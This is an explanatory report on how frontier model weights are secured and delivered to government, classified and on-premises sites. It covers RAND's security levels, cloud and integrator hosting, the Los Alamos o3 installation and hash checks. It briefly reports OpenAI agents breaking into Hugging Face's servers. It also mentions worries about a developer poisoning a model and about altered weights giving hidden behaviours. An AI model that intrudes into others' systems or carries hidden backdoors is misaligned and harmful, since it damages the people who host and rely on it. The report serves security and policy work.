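# Deploying frontier model weights into government and on-premises environments

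## What model weights are and why their location matters

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Most organisations use such models over the internet. The company that trained the model, called the developer, runs it on machines it controls, and customers send requests and receive answers. Since 2025 developers have also installed frontier models on classified government networks, in clouds that serve a single country and in data centres that customers run. Each installation puts a copy of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, on hardware that another organisation may own, guard or administer.

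### The file and how a machine runs it

During training, a developer passes large amounts of text and other data through a neural network and gradually adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The final values are the weights, which are stored as one or more files of long numerical tables. To use them, an operator also needs the architecture, which specifies how the tables fit together, and software to do the arithmetic. Neither would be much of an obstacle to someone who stole the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, points out that the architecture is far smaller than the weights and harder to keep secret, and that it may be possible to reconstruct it from the weights.

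Inference is the process of running a trained model. In outline, a language model's software splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The processor multiplies those lists by the tables of weights, layer after layer, to produce a score for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights do not change during inference, but the processor needs their actual values for each multiplication. Encryption can protect the file on a disk or in transit, but the weights ordinarily have to be decrypted before the processor can use them, and anyone able to read the machine's memory at that point can in principle read the weights.

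The size of the file follows from two quantities:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is one learned number. A model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte (TB) at one byte per parameter, 2 TB at two bytes, and 500 GB at four bits, which is half a byte. Developers of closed models (those whose weights stay with the company) do not publish these sizes. For GPT-4, RAND had only an outsider's estimate that the file was terabytes in size.

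The size of a model's weights helps protect them, because a large file takes a long time to copy over a slow connection. RAND gives the example of a server that returns no more than 400 kilobytes an hour to the people working on it. At that rate, a 1 TB file would take about 285 years to extract. But four-bit copies of models still perform decently, and a thief might get dangerous capabilities from only part of a model, so RAND advised defenders to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller than the real one. Extracting a file a tenth of the size would still take about 28 years. This protection works only where the defender controls the connection, and someone with physical access to the machine could bypass it by removing a drive.

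Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. The copy runs on suitable hardware without a licence check or an outside connection. The developer can sue if it knows whom to sue, but it cannot disable the copy. A thief's advantage fades as newer models overtake the stolen one, but using it is still cheap. RAND compared a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 with an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens.

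Few such losses are publicly known. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is limited reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

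### The usual arrangement

Customers ordinarily use a model without receiving its weights. Their software sends a request to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API), the servers run the model, and only the output comes back. Someone who collects enough outputs can still train an imitation of the model on them, a technique known as distillation, but the developer can see requests, refuse them, close accounts and replace the model.

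A developer that keeps control of its model's weights is better able to detect and stop misuse. Anthropic found people using its closed Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned and reported the accounts. The company's oversight of a closed system helped make the discovery possible, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, so users can run the model on their own hardware and remove its safety constraints. Unauthorised access through an account is also less serious than the loss of the weights, because the company can withdraw that access once it finds out. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview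 model.

### Ownership, custody, administration and control

Four things that the usual arrangement keeps more or less together come apart when the weights move.

Ownership means that the developer holds the legal rights in the weights and licenses their use. The licence can forbid copying or require the customer to delete the file when the contract ends. Its terms depend on the customer's good faith and on the courts, which usually act after a breach.

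Custody is physical or administrative possession of a copy of the weights. A custodian cannot always use the copy, since they may hold an encrypted file without the key.

Administration is control over the machine, including the power to install software, read memory, swap parts or create accounts. A contractor's engineers may have this control without any rights in the model or formal responsibility for the weights file, yet they can be the people best placed to copy it.

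Control over the model's behaviour means deciding which version runs, who may use it and which requests it will answer. Developers build some of this control into the weights by training models to refuse certain requests, but the rest is separate from the weights. RUSI (2026), the British defence and security institute, distinguishes a model, the trained network with its architecture and weights, from the larger system it is integrated into. The developer's classifiers, filters and monitoring belong to the system, so a customer who receives only the weights does not get them. Somebody then has to decide whether to install them at the new site and who may switch them off.

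A developer that rents servers from a cloud company already shares custody of the weights and some administration with that company. A government installation can divide these roles much further. For example, a ministry might keep the weights in its own building, while a defence contractor runs the servers and the ministry's security office sets the filters. The developer would still own the weights, but it could not delete them or see who copies them, and it would learn of misuse only if the ministry or the contractor reported it.

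One reason customers want some control over a model is that its safeguards can block legitimate uses. After OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face tried to use closed models in its investigation. CBS News reported that the models' safeguards treated the reverse engineering as an attempted exploit and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. A defence or intelligence agency could expect the same problem in much of its legitimate work.

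### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of how well an organisation guards its weights now use a scale from RAND's 2024 report. The scale grades defences by the strongest attacker they should stop, and each level includes all the measures from the levels below.

| Level | Attacker the defences should stop | Some of the measures RAND added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers making wholly untargeted attacks | Access controls and logs, multifactor authentication |
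| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate-effort attempts | Storage on servers only, never on laptops; outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees and other insiders | A few central copies; no direct reading of the weights, even by authorised staff |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations, which can mount more than 100 a year | Physically separate storage; limits on output built into the hardware |
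| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network or a tamper-proof module; nobody works on the system alone |

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" the class of attacker its level is meant to stop. For SL5, it required only that someone could plausibly claim this, and added that nobody could yet reach that level. RAND based its lists of security measures on interviews with about thirty experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3's measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state attackers. RAND therefore offered the lists as a rough guide, not as a standard or compliance regime.

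RAND's scale is hard to apply to weights on a customer's premises. RAND included on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model, among the five settings it considered, but it wrote its measures for AI developers to apply to themselves. Its SL3 measures bar third-party services from accessing the weights, which, read literally, rules out many of the arrangements in which a contractor or cloud company hosts a copy. The scale also covers insiders only from SL3 up, and RAND mostly had the developer's own employees in mind. At a customer's site, the people with equivalent access work for someone else, and the developer may not be allowed to inspect how they are vetted. RAND's analysis of state attackers mostly assumed a foreign government stealing weights in secret, whereas a government that hosts a model already has a copy by agreement.

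Since 2025 other groups have extended the scale and begun to turn it into requirements. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 with participants from AI companies, government and the data-centre industry, wants developers to be able to reach the top level by 2028 or 2029. The March 2026 first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Its requirements are additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US standards institute's catalogue of security controls, and the draft starts with those that take years to prepare, such as requirements for buildings and chips. Weights would sit in isolated enclaves, each inside a single facility, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave.

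RAND had dealt only with theft, copying and imitation, but the draft by Thiergart and colleagues also aims to protect integrity and availability, so that nobody can tamper with a model or put it out of action. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden backdoors in models, similarly calls for voluntary standards under which operators would verify that the weights they run are unaltered. Tampering becomes a greater concern with every copy outside the developer's buildings. A follow-up by RAND applies five matching levels to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, which is harder to contain than a file because it is spread across documents and people's memories.

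None of this sets a rule for deliveries to customers. Thiergart and colleagues describe a network for development, training and the developer's internal use, and their main case is a laboratory close to automating AI research. They promise that later versions will map Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's grade for cloud environments that may hold data up to Secret, to RAND's scale. A government accredits a site by formally deciding that a system there is secure enough for certain data. Until someone does the mapping, that accreditation cannot be converted into a number on RAND's scale.

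*Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that frontier companies are broadly at SL3, with a few measures from SL4. Anthropic, for instance, allows only approved programs to run and limits outgoing traffic, though it enforces that limit in the network, while SL4 requires enforcement in hardware. The estimate is one writer's judgement from public documents, and AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* considers it impossible to place each company exactly. If the estimate is about right, a well-guarded classified facility may protect the weights from outside hackers better than the developer's own servers do, and the developer's concern shifts towards people inside the facility.

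### Two parties with something to hide

Inference puts the customer's text and the developer's weights on the same machine, both in readable form. The customer wants to keep its data hidden from the developer, but if the model stays with the developer, a ministry or hospital has to send its documents to a private company's servers and rely on that company's promises about who will look at them. This is normally unacceptable for classified material, and it is impossible for a customer with an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or to less trusted networks.

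If the model moves to the customer, the developer is exposed instead. It hands over the product of its most expensive work and relies on the host, whoever operates the hardware, to prevent copying. The developer wants to keep the weights hidden from the host, partly for financial reasons and partly to prevent misuse, since a leaked copy may run without safeguards.

Confidential computing, which runs software in a hardware-protected area meant to be unreadable to the machine's operator, could eventually serve both. It was not ready for this in 2024. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still listed it among the ten most important tasks for the field, along with the tamper-proof weight module that RAND had wanted for on-premises copies at SL5.

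Secrecy for the customer also makes it harder for the developer to protect the model, a problem that encryption alone does not remove. RAND's protections at SL3 include monitoring requests for signs that someone is trying to break the model's safeguards or distil a copy from its answers. On a classified network, the customer wants to hide those requests.

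## The arrangements under which governments and customers host frontier models

How much a developer and a government customer must reveal to each other depends on where the model runs and who operates the machine. Five arrangements are in use or on offer: a government-only region of a commercial cloud, an air-gapped cloud at the customer's site, an integrator's platform, a machine the customer owns, and open weights that the customer keeps and retrains. These can overlap, for example when an integrator runs its platform inside a government cloud region.

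Practical control of the weights at a site depends on who owns the hardware, who administers the system, who holds the encryption keys and who reads the logs. The hardware's owner keeps the drives when the contract ends. Administrators and key holders may be able to access the weights. Logs show who used the model and for what, so the people who read them are best placed to notice misuse.

The last question is who can install updates, since that access can be used for both safety fixes and sabotage. On a podcast in March 2026, Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's under secretary for research and engineering, worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model", for instance by training it to hallucinate on purpose or to ignore instructions (Fortune, 2026). A customer with that concern will want to decide which version it runs.

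### A government region of a commercial cloud

A cloud region is a group of data centres that a cloud company offers as one location. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has two regions for US government work, which it calls GovCloud. Customers in both can use Bedrock, a service that provides models from several developers through a single API, without managing any servers. The choice of models varies by region.

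AWS takes custody of the models. In each region it keeps one "model deployment account" per developer, which the Bedrock team owns and operates. The developer delivers a model to AWS, and AWS copies the developer's inference and training software into that account. AWS says developers have no access to these accounts. A developer would therefore need AWS's help to read logs kept there or to replace the model. Because AWS operates all the accounts, models from several developers can run under one administrator. AWS gives the example of a military system that uses a small model to sort sensor data, a reasoning model to assess threats and a third to patch software, all through the same API.

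AWS also does some of the monitoring that a developer would do on its own servers. The European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks for breaches of AWS's terms or the developer's. AWS calls its approach to customer data "zero operator access", but it reserves the right to store or review inputs and outputs in limited circumstances. According to the same document, services vary by region, so the arrangements in GovCloud may differ.

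An agency's application may run in a government cloud region but send its requests to a model whose weights are in a commercial region. AWS, for example, explains how applications in GovCloud can call models in its standard commercial regions, and recommends an encrypted internet connection for pilot projects.

### An air-gapped cloud at the customer's site

Some cloud companies install their servers and software in the customer's own building. Google provides part of its cloud this way through the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, and has offered its Gemini models on it since 2025. Google both trains Gemini and supplies the cloud, so it does not need a separate cloud company to host the model for the customer, as other developers do when they offer their models through AWS.

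An air gap limits how the developer can maintain and oversee its model. In a connected region, the host can replace a faulty version remotely, but at an air-gapped site someone has to carry the new version in, or send it through a controlled transfer point, and then install it. The developer can supply a fix for a dangerous flaw but cannot make the site use it. Logs stay on site unless the customer releases them, and the developer cannot close an account remotely.

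Security-cleared engineers from the vendor, a contractor or the customer could administer an air-gapped system. Google would keep technical control of Gemini in someone else's building if its own engineers ran the system, but would give up that control if the customer's staff ran it.

### An integrator's platform

Palantir, an American data-analysis company, is an integrator for the US military, meaning that it combines other companies' products into a system for it. Palantir trains no frontier models, but Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) describes it as a growing competitor to OpenAI and Anthropic in providing the platform through which governments deploy AI. Its main military product is the Maven Smart System, which helps staff analyse data and plan strikes. The Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), says Maven has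 replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems.

Military staff work in Maven, and the developer's model runs behind it, so the platform can stay in use when the model is replaced. Anthropic's Claude reached the department's classified work through Palantir, but early in 2026 the department and Anthropic fell out over the company's demand for limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and began to remove its models. In March, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said Palantir's products were integrated with Anthropic's and would probably work with other models in future (Bloomberg, *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat*, 2026).

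By October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, was saying that the Pentagon had finished replacing Anthropic's AI and that the change had not affected operations. People who build applications on Palantir's platform now choose among several models, according to The Next Web's *Palantir CTO says the Pentagon has already replaced Anthropic’s AI* (2026). Sankar also said that the freedom to switch was driving Palantir's commercial growth, so he has a reason to make switching sound easy. Even so, a developer whose model is one of several on a platform has less leverage than a sole supplier, because the customer can continue without it.

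An outsider cannot tell where a model's weights are from its availability in Maven. Palantir's software could call a model that a cloud company hosts in a classified region, in which case the cloud company would hold the weights. Palantir could also run a copy on servers that its own engineers administer. Military users might not notice the difference, but the developer would be trusting a different company with its model.

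### A machine the customer owns

A customer can also have the weights installed on a computer it already owns, as Los Alamos National Laboratory did with an OpenAI model on its Venado supercomputer. An air-gapped cloud comes with the vendor's software for managing the machines, but on a customer's computer the model usually has to fit into a system the customer's staff set up for other work, with its existing accounts, maintenance routines and security rules.

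The developer can negotiate some protection, such as keeping the encryption keys or sending its own engineers to install each version. Both require the cooperation of the customer, who controls the building and the machine. The terms also differ between sites, and two laboratories with identical hardware could give the developer very different rights. Knowing that the customer owns the machine is therefore not enough to determine those rights.

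### Open weights that the customer keeps and retrains

When a model's weights are open, its developer does not need to keep them secret. In June 2026 Palantir and the chip company NVIDIA announced an offer based on NVIDIA's open Nemotron models for US agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Palantir will use Nemotron to build customised models that run in air-gapped environments. According to NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments*, agencies can run these models on their own infrastructure, train them further on their own data and keep full ownership of the results, including the weights. Palantir's software manages the deployment and controls which data the model may use.

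NVIDIA describes the weights of a retrained Nemotron model as encoding an agency's "operational knowledge". A copy trained on an agency's records may reveal something about those records, so the agency has to guard the file much as it guards the records themselves. It also has to decide for itself whether each retrained version is safe to use.

An agency that owns the weights still depends on its suppliers. It would still need Palantir's platform or a replacement, and the offer assumes NVIDIA hardware. NVIDIA promises "frontier-quality" models but gives no test results. It also presents the offer as available now but names no agency that has taken it up. Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, also describes the product launch without naming an installation.

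### Who controls what

The table gives the answers for each arrangement. "Not researched" marks an open question and does not imply that the parties keep the answer secret. "Not stated" means that NVIDIA's announcement does not address the point.

| Arrangement | Who owns the hardware | Who has administrator access | Who holds the encryption keys | Who sees the logs | Who can install an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
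| Government cloud region (AWS GovCloud with Bedrock) | AWS | AWS, for the accounts that hold the models; the developer has no access to them | Not researched | AWS may review some inputs and outputs under its European rules; the developer cannot enter the model accounts | The developer delivers a version and AWS installs it |
| Air-gapped cloud (Google Distributed Cloud) | Not researched; the hardware is at the customer's site | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched; nothing leaves over a network | Not researched; someone has to bring the update to the site |
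| Integrator's platform (Palantir) | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched; users choose among the models already there |
| Machine the customer owns | The customer | Not researched; depends on the site | Not researched; depends on the site | Not researched; depends on the site | Not researched; depends on the site |
| Open weights (Palantir and NVIDIA Nemotron) | The customer, when it uses its own infrastructure | Not stated | Not stated | The customer controls auditing, according to NVIDIA | The customer can retrain the model; not stated for Palantir's software |

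The developer's position is clearest at the two ends of the table. A developer that uses a government cloud region hands its closed model to a large company that hosts models as a business and has its own reasons to protect them. A developer that releases open weights gives up control when it publishes them. In the three arrangements between these, the developer hands over a closed model under terms that can vary by contract, and those terms determine whether the host's staff could copy it.

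### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the War Department, announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. The agreements cover networks at IL6, which is for data up to Secret, and IL7, which is for more restricted data. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Early reports listed seven because the department added Oracle later that day, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*.

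The eight companies do not all supply the same thing. Michael told CNBC that the department had wanted open-source models, proprietary models and "infrastructure companies like Microsoft and AWS". An infrastructure company could fulfil its agreement by providing servers for someone else's model. Oracle, for instance, already had ten cloud regions for the US government and its customers, some cleared for IL6 and Top Secret work, according to *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026).

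An agreement to deploy a model does not show that anyone has installed its weights. The department described deployment as a future step, writing that the companies "will provide resources to deploy their capabilities". DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* reported that it was unclear whether all eight had permission to operate on the classified networks or whether some were still seeking it, and Pentagon spokespeople did not respond to its questions. Federal News Network could not establish when the models would become available. An agreement also does not imply that the customer will have a copy on its own machines. OpenAI's terms with the department, for example, provide for deployment only in the cloud.

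### GenAI.mil

The department's best-documented deployment is GenAI.mil, a website where military personnel, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial models for work with sensitive but unclassified information, at IL5. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

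The department counted 1.3 million users by May 2026. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) reported that the number had passed 1.7 million by the end of August, more than half of the roughly 3 million people the platform is meant to serve. These are the department's own figures, and they include anyone who has used the platform, however rarely. Some users had little choice, since the Navy ordered its organisations to move to GenAI.mil by 30 April.

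There is some evidence of serious use. The department told Congress that nine writers in an Army corps had used the platform to produce a complete set of orders for an exercise in six weeks, which normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. Other users find it limited. One official complained in September that they could not connect GenAI.mil to their inbox or build agents with it, and said they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems.

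ChatGPT took nearly seven months to go from announcement to working service on GenAI.mil. OpenAI announced the plan on 9 February 2026, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. In June it expected to start in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). Users got access for unclassified work at the end of August. A former defence official told Defense One that models for GenAI.mil have to go through security testing involving the Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency.

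Reports have sometimes failed to distinguish GenAI.mil from the classified networks. In *Cameron Stanley*, Edwards (2026) wrote in July that GenAI.mil already hosted products from most of the eight companies at IL6 and IL7. But the same article quotes Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, as saying that it was still "looking at" higher classification levels. In late August, Military Times described GenAI.mil as an IL5 platform separate from the department's classified AI work. Edwards probably confused the platform with the May agreements.

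### Models in classified use since May

Michael gave the strongest evidence of new classified deployments on 10 September 2026, when he told reporters that about 90% of the department's classified work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. All the work in Maven had moved "months ago". He added that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than either (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). People can only compare models they have used, so these comparisons are better evidence of deployment than a signed agreement.

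A month later Sankar said the department was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nemotron. He named the same models as Michael and added two more. Both men had an interest in presenting the change as a success, since Michael's department was in court with Anthropic and Sankar's company sells the platform. But they agree that at least OpenAI's and xAI's models have been working in Maven.

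Neither Michael nor Sankar said where the weights are stored. Their descriptions would fit a model running in a cloud company's classified region or on the department's own servers. Their remarks also do not show that all eight companies have delivered something. Sankar did not name Reflection, for example, and neither man said which cloud companies host the models.

### The CoreWeave and Leidos plan

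More hosts are preparing to enter the market. On 30 July 2026 CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents AI chips to the largest developers, announced a plan with the defence contractor Leidos to serve US intelligence and defence agencies. CoreWeave would install its platform in sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the sealed and accredited rooms where agencies work with classified intelligence. Leidos would handle accreditation, security architecture, cyber operations and the connection to the agencies' systems, according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026).

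The plan would split the host's role between CoreWeave and Leidos. CoreWeave knows how to run large clusters of AI chips but, as Constantin points out, a commercial cloud provider cannot handle accreditation by itself. A developer that placed a closed model there would have to rely on CoreWeave for the platform, Leidos for security and the agency for control of the room. Its contract would need to specify which of the three could access the unencrypted weights.

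## How weights were installed at Los Alamos

The best-documented physical delivery of a frontier model's weights was to Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, one of the three main US nuclear weapons laboratories. In 2025 OpenAI installed o3 on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. o3 was then OpenAI's leading reasoning model, a type of model that works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. Venado has 2,560 NVIDIA chips that each combine an ordinary processor with a graphics processor, the type of chip that does most AI computing.

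### From the agreement to the announcement

OpenAI announced an agreement with the US national laboratories on 30 January 2025. It planned to work with Microsoft to put "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado for researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025). OpenAI did not explain what Microsoft would do at the site. For nuclear security work, it promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances. It did not say whether it could veto a use.

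On the same day, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would move Venado to a secure, classified network. Until then, researchers had used the machine for a wide range of science. *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025) describes one team that trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict how materials break.

The weights arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025. An OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought them in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026). The reporter, Joshua Keating, visited the laboratory in January 2026 and interviewed several officials, but he does not say who told him about the delivery. The laboratory's announcements do not mention how the weights arrived, so the account of the briefcases relies on this one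 article, published almost a year later. The article discloses that Vox's publisher has a partnership agreement with OpenAI.

Scientists at all three laboratories use the model from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start and that he was surprised how fast people came to depend on the model.

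On 28 August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado computer was running o3 on a classified network. Researchers would use the machine to study how plutonium ages and to work on safeguards against biological threats, among other things. The laboratory's director, Thom Mason, called it the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government computer of this kind.

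### When Venado joined the classified network

Published accounts disagree about whether Venado was already on the classified network when the weights arrived. According to Vox, researchers first used Venado for general science, and the laboratory moved it to the secure network in August for weapons research. The essay *classified frontier* (2026), which is commentary rather than original reporting, says someone had to carry the weights in by briefcase because Venado was already cut off from the internet.

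Los Alamos National Laboratory's statements from 2025 suggest that Venado moved earlier than Vox reports. On 15 May the laboratory described Venado's new role "as it moves to a classified network", and Mark Chadwick, the associate director for simulation and computation, said the move had "happened quickly". The laboratory's 28 August announcement dated the move to "earlier this year", which would be an odd way to describe a move made that month. Executive Gov, a trade publication, dates the move to "early in 2025", but this seems to be its own reading of the August announcement.

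The move was therefore under way or about to begin by mid-May and complete by 28 August. Vox and the laboratory could both be right if staff disconnected Venado in the spring, spent the summer preparing it and opened it to weapons researchers in August. The weights probably arrived during that transition. In its spring 2026 magazine, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) says OpenAI models began running on Venado "about a year ago", which fits a start soon after the May delivery better than one in late August.

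If Venado still had an outside connection in May, OpenAI could have sent the weights over a network but chose to carry them in on drives, perhaps because it considered this safer or because the move was imminent. Whether the delivery came before or after the move also affects what could happen to the drives afterwards, because special rules apply to storage media that have been connected to a classified system.

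### The stages of a delivery

Public accounts of the Los Alamos installation cover only some of the steps needed to put a model on an isolated system. The table lists what they report alongside general US government practice for bringing data into classified systems. Practice varies between agencies, and the laboratory may have done things differently.

| Stage | Documented for Los Alamos | General government practice |
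|---|---|---|
| Packaging and encryption | Locked metal briefcases; nothing public about encryption | Encrypt the drives and send the key separately |
| Transport | An OpenAI representative with armed security | An approved courier, tamper-evident packaging and a signature at each handover |
| Transfer onto the network | Nothing public | Scan for malicious software on a separate computer, then copy the files across |
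| Integrity check | Nothing public | Compare cryptographic hashes or check a digital signature |
| Loading | o3 runs on Venado's NVIDIA chips | Copy to the machine's storage, test, then admit users |
| Later updates | None announced | Repeat the earlier stages |
| Disposal of the media | Nothing public | Store the drives as classified items or destroy them |

An isolated machine cannot download missing components, so the developer must deliver the inference software and every library it depends on along with the weights. Venado's processors use the Arm design, while much data-centre software is written for a different one, so OpenAI may have had to prepare an Arm version. If the developer encrypts the drives and sends the key by another route, a thief who takes the briefcases cannot read the data.

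The armed guards at Los Alamos were presumably protecting OpenAI's property, since weights that come straight from a developer contain no government secrets. Vox does not say who employed the guards. Unlike guards, the usual signatures and tamper-evident packaging show afterwards whether anyone had a chance to copy or swap the drives.

Staff scan files for malicious software before letting them into the classified network. Some sites then send the files through a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction. Some common formats for weights can carry program code that runs when someone opens the file, while others hold only numbers and labels. A scan may find hostile code, but it cannot detect whether someone has changed the numbers to give the model a hidden behaviour.

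A cryptographic hash can reveal such a change if it happened after the developer packed the file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a US government standard, produces 256 bits:

h = SHA-256(file)

Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of h, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. The developer calculates h before departure, and the site calculates it again after copying the file. If the two values match, the site can treat its copy as identical to the original.

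The site also has to know that its value of h is correct. If an attacker replaced both the file and the hash that came with it, the replacement file would pass the test. To prevent this, the developer can send the hash by a separate route or sign it with a private key whose public counterpart the site already has. Neither method would detect tampering on the developer's premises before the hash was calculated.

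Staff then copy the weights to the machine's shared storage, and the inference software spreads them across the chips that will run the model. Each of Venado's graphics processors has roughly 100 GB of fast memory, so a 1 TB model would need ten or more of them, though OpenAI has not published o3's size. Before admitting users, engineers can run a fixed set of prompts and compare the answers with results from the developer's servers. By then, the delivery drives, shared storage and chips' memory all hold copies of the weights, and backups may too.

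An update normally goes through the same stages, and even a small correction to a model's behavior can require a complete new set of weights. A developer that updates a model on its own servers every few weeks could find it hard to keep an isolated copy up to date.

### Why the drives normally stay

Once someone connects a writable drive to a classified system, security rules normally require the drive to be treated as classified at that system's level. Classified data could have been written to it deliberately, by mistake or by malicious software. Checking the visible files cannot rule this out, because solid-state drives have spare areas that ordinary software can neither read nor overwrite. Agencies therefore protect the drive like other classified media or destroy it. The National Security Agency's methods for destroying classified solid-state drives include grinding them into particles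 about 2 mm across.

Staff can avoid triggering the rule by reading the original drive on an unclassified transfer computer, so that the drive never connects to the classified side. They can also use write-once discs or a write-blocking device. OpenAI might have got its drives back from Los Alamos through one of these methods, or because Venado was still unclassified in May, but what happened to the drives is not public.

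Even if OpenAI got the drives back, the working copy would remain on Venado's storage, which is subject to the same rules. When the agreement ends, OpenAI can ask the laboratory to delete the files and certify that it has done so, or to destroy the key if the stored copy is encrypted. The laboratory might let OpenAI's cleared researchers watch. When a new version replaces an old one, the old weights also remain until laboratory staff have deleted every copy.

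Further training on classified data would make the weights even harder to retrieve. Vox describes the results of more than 1,000 US nuclear tests as training data for AI, but neither Vox nor the laboratory reports that anyone has retrained o3 on them. Answering users' questions would not put nuclear secrets into o3's weights, but retraining could. The government would then have reason to classify the weights and withhold them from OpenAI staff without the right clearance, even though OpenAI owned the original model.

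### Whether newer models have followed

Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory appears to have announced a newer model on Venado since August 2025. The laboratory may also have started with more models than o3. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that oversees the three laboratories, referred to "o-series reasoning models" in its own version of the August announcement (NNSA, 2025). An August 2026 factsheet still lists Venado among the laboratory's strengths in AI (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026). The laboratory could have updated the model without telling the public, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that the model is unchanged. If it has not updated the model, its weapons scientists are relying on one they received more than a year ago.

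Los Alamos also has a chatbot called Terrier on its classified network, which searches more than two million weapons documents. The laboratory says Terrier uses large language models but does not name them, so Terrier is not evidence that a second frontier model has been installed. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia share the copy of o3 on Venado, so their use of it does not imply that those laboratories have their own copies.

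The most likely destinations for a new delivery of weights are Mission and Vision, two supercomputers planned for Los Alamos. One is for weapons research and the other is for less sensitive science, including the kind of work that could no longer use Venado after it moved. Vox expected both to start in summer 2026. In July, however, NNSA (2026) said that only a first server would arrive that summer, for testing, and that full deployment would follow in 2027 and 2028. NNSA expects the machines to run AI agents but names no model or developer. The laboratory might be able to copy o3 from Venado without a new delivery, but it is not public whether its agreement with OpenAI allows this.

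## How security duties are divided among developer, host and customer

A copy of a model's weights at a customer's site needs as much protection as the copies on the developer's servers, but the developer's security staff are usually not there to protect it. Cloud companies and their customers have long had a similar problem, because customers run software on machines they cannot inspect. They divide the work under the shared-responsibility model, in which the cloud company lists the security tasks it will perform and leaves the rest to the customer.

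### The cloud industry's model

AWS describes itself as responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer as responsible for security "in" the cloud. AWS guards the buildings, replaces faulty hardware and maintains the software that isolates customers' work from one another. The customer manages accounts and permissions and looks after its own data. The exact division depends on the service. A customer that rents a bare virtual server has to patch the operating system itself, while AWS does the patching for a managed service such as Bedrock.

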